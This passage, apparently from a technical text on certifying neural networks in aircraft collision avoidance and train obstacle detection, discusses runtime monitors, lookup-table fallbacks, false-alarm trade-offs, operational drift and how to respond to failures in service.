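The monitor can be exact when the network has only a few numerical inputs. Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed such a design for ACAS Xu in 2021. They divide the encounters into boxes and try to prove for each box that the network's advisory agrees with the original lookup table. The aircraft uses the network in boxes where the proof succeeds. For the other boxes, it keeps the relevant part of the table and looks up the advisory there. The monitor needs only a few comparisons to find the box, and a failed proof increases memory use without reducing safety.

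In the simplified VerticalCAS system, the networks disagree with 5.1 per cent of the table. Keeping only that part of the table would take about 62 megabytes, some 600 times as much as the networks. A real design would keep more, since verifiers also fail to prove some boxes in which the network is right. The combined system is also only as safe as the table.

Camera images offer no such simple check. In 2019, Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues published one method, a monitor that stores the activation patterns in a late layer for training images the network classified correctly. It raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a chosen number of units. This can detect unfamiliar inputs, but an image with an overlooked obstacle may produce exactly the same pattern as an empty track, in which case the monitor is wrong for the same reason as the network.

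False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. If a camera takes ten images per second and the monitor wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Waiting for several rejections in a row before raising an alarm reduces the number of false alarms but delays the handover.

The rail design relies on cruder checks. Its sensors detect dense fog when successive images are identical and show no distinct shapes, and a sandstorm or snow when the image resembles random noise. A module also reports an error if its two channels disagree for an extended period. When a fault makes the detector unreliable, the train brakes. This is a reasonable backup for a freight train, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup must be able to keep it flying.

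### When the environment changes

The evidence for a system can become invalid even if its software doesn't change. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1 per cent of dry scenes and 2 per cent of snowy ones. Moving it from a route where 5 per cent of scenes are snowy to a mountain route where 20 per cent are snowy raises its overall failure rate from 0.195 to 0.48 per cent. The assessor can calculate this by adjusting the proportions of dry and snowy scenes. But if the mountain snow also buries the signals, the 2 per cent rate may no longer hold, and the assessor needs a fresh sample from the new route.

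Replacing a camera may slightly alter every image without changing any of the human-defined categories. A proof about flight at fixed speeds remains true after traffic gets faster, but it applies to fewer encounters.

Operators can watch for such changes by counting how often each region occurs. If 5 per cent of scenes are expected to be snowy, 10,000 independent scenes should include about 500 snowy ones, with a standard deviation of about 22. A count of 700 would be clear evidence that the operational profile has changed. Because this calculation assumes independent scenes, operators should count separate journeys or widely spaced scenes, not successive video frames. EASA advises authorities to ask how an operator will detect drifting data, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

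The right response to a single failure in service depends on the claim the assessor accepted. If the region was proved safe, a failure means that the specification, the model of the environment, a sensor or the verification tool is wrong, and operation there should stop until someone finds out which. If the region was uniform only on the tests so far, the failure is a counterexample, and the developers have to correct the network or split the region. If the claim was a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the assessor has already accepted up to ten failures in 10,000 uses. Even at the permitted limit, twenty or more would occur by chance in only about one in 300 sets of 10,000 uses, so that many would justify withdrawing the approval for that region.
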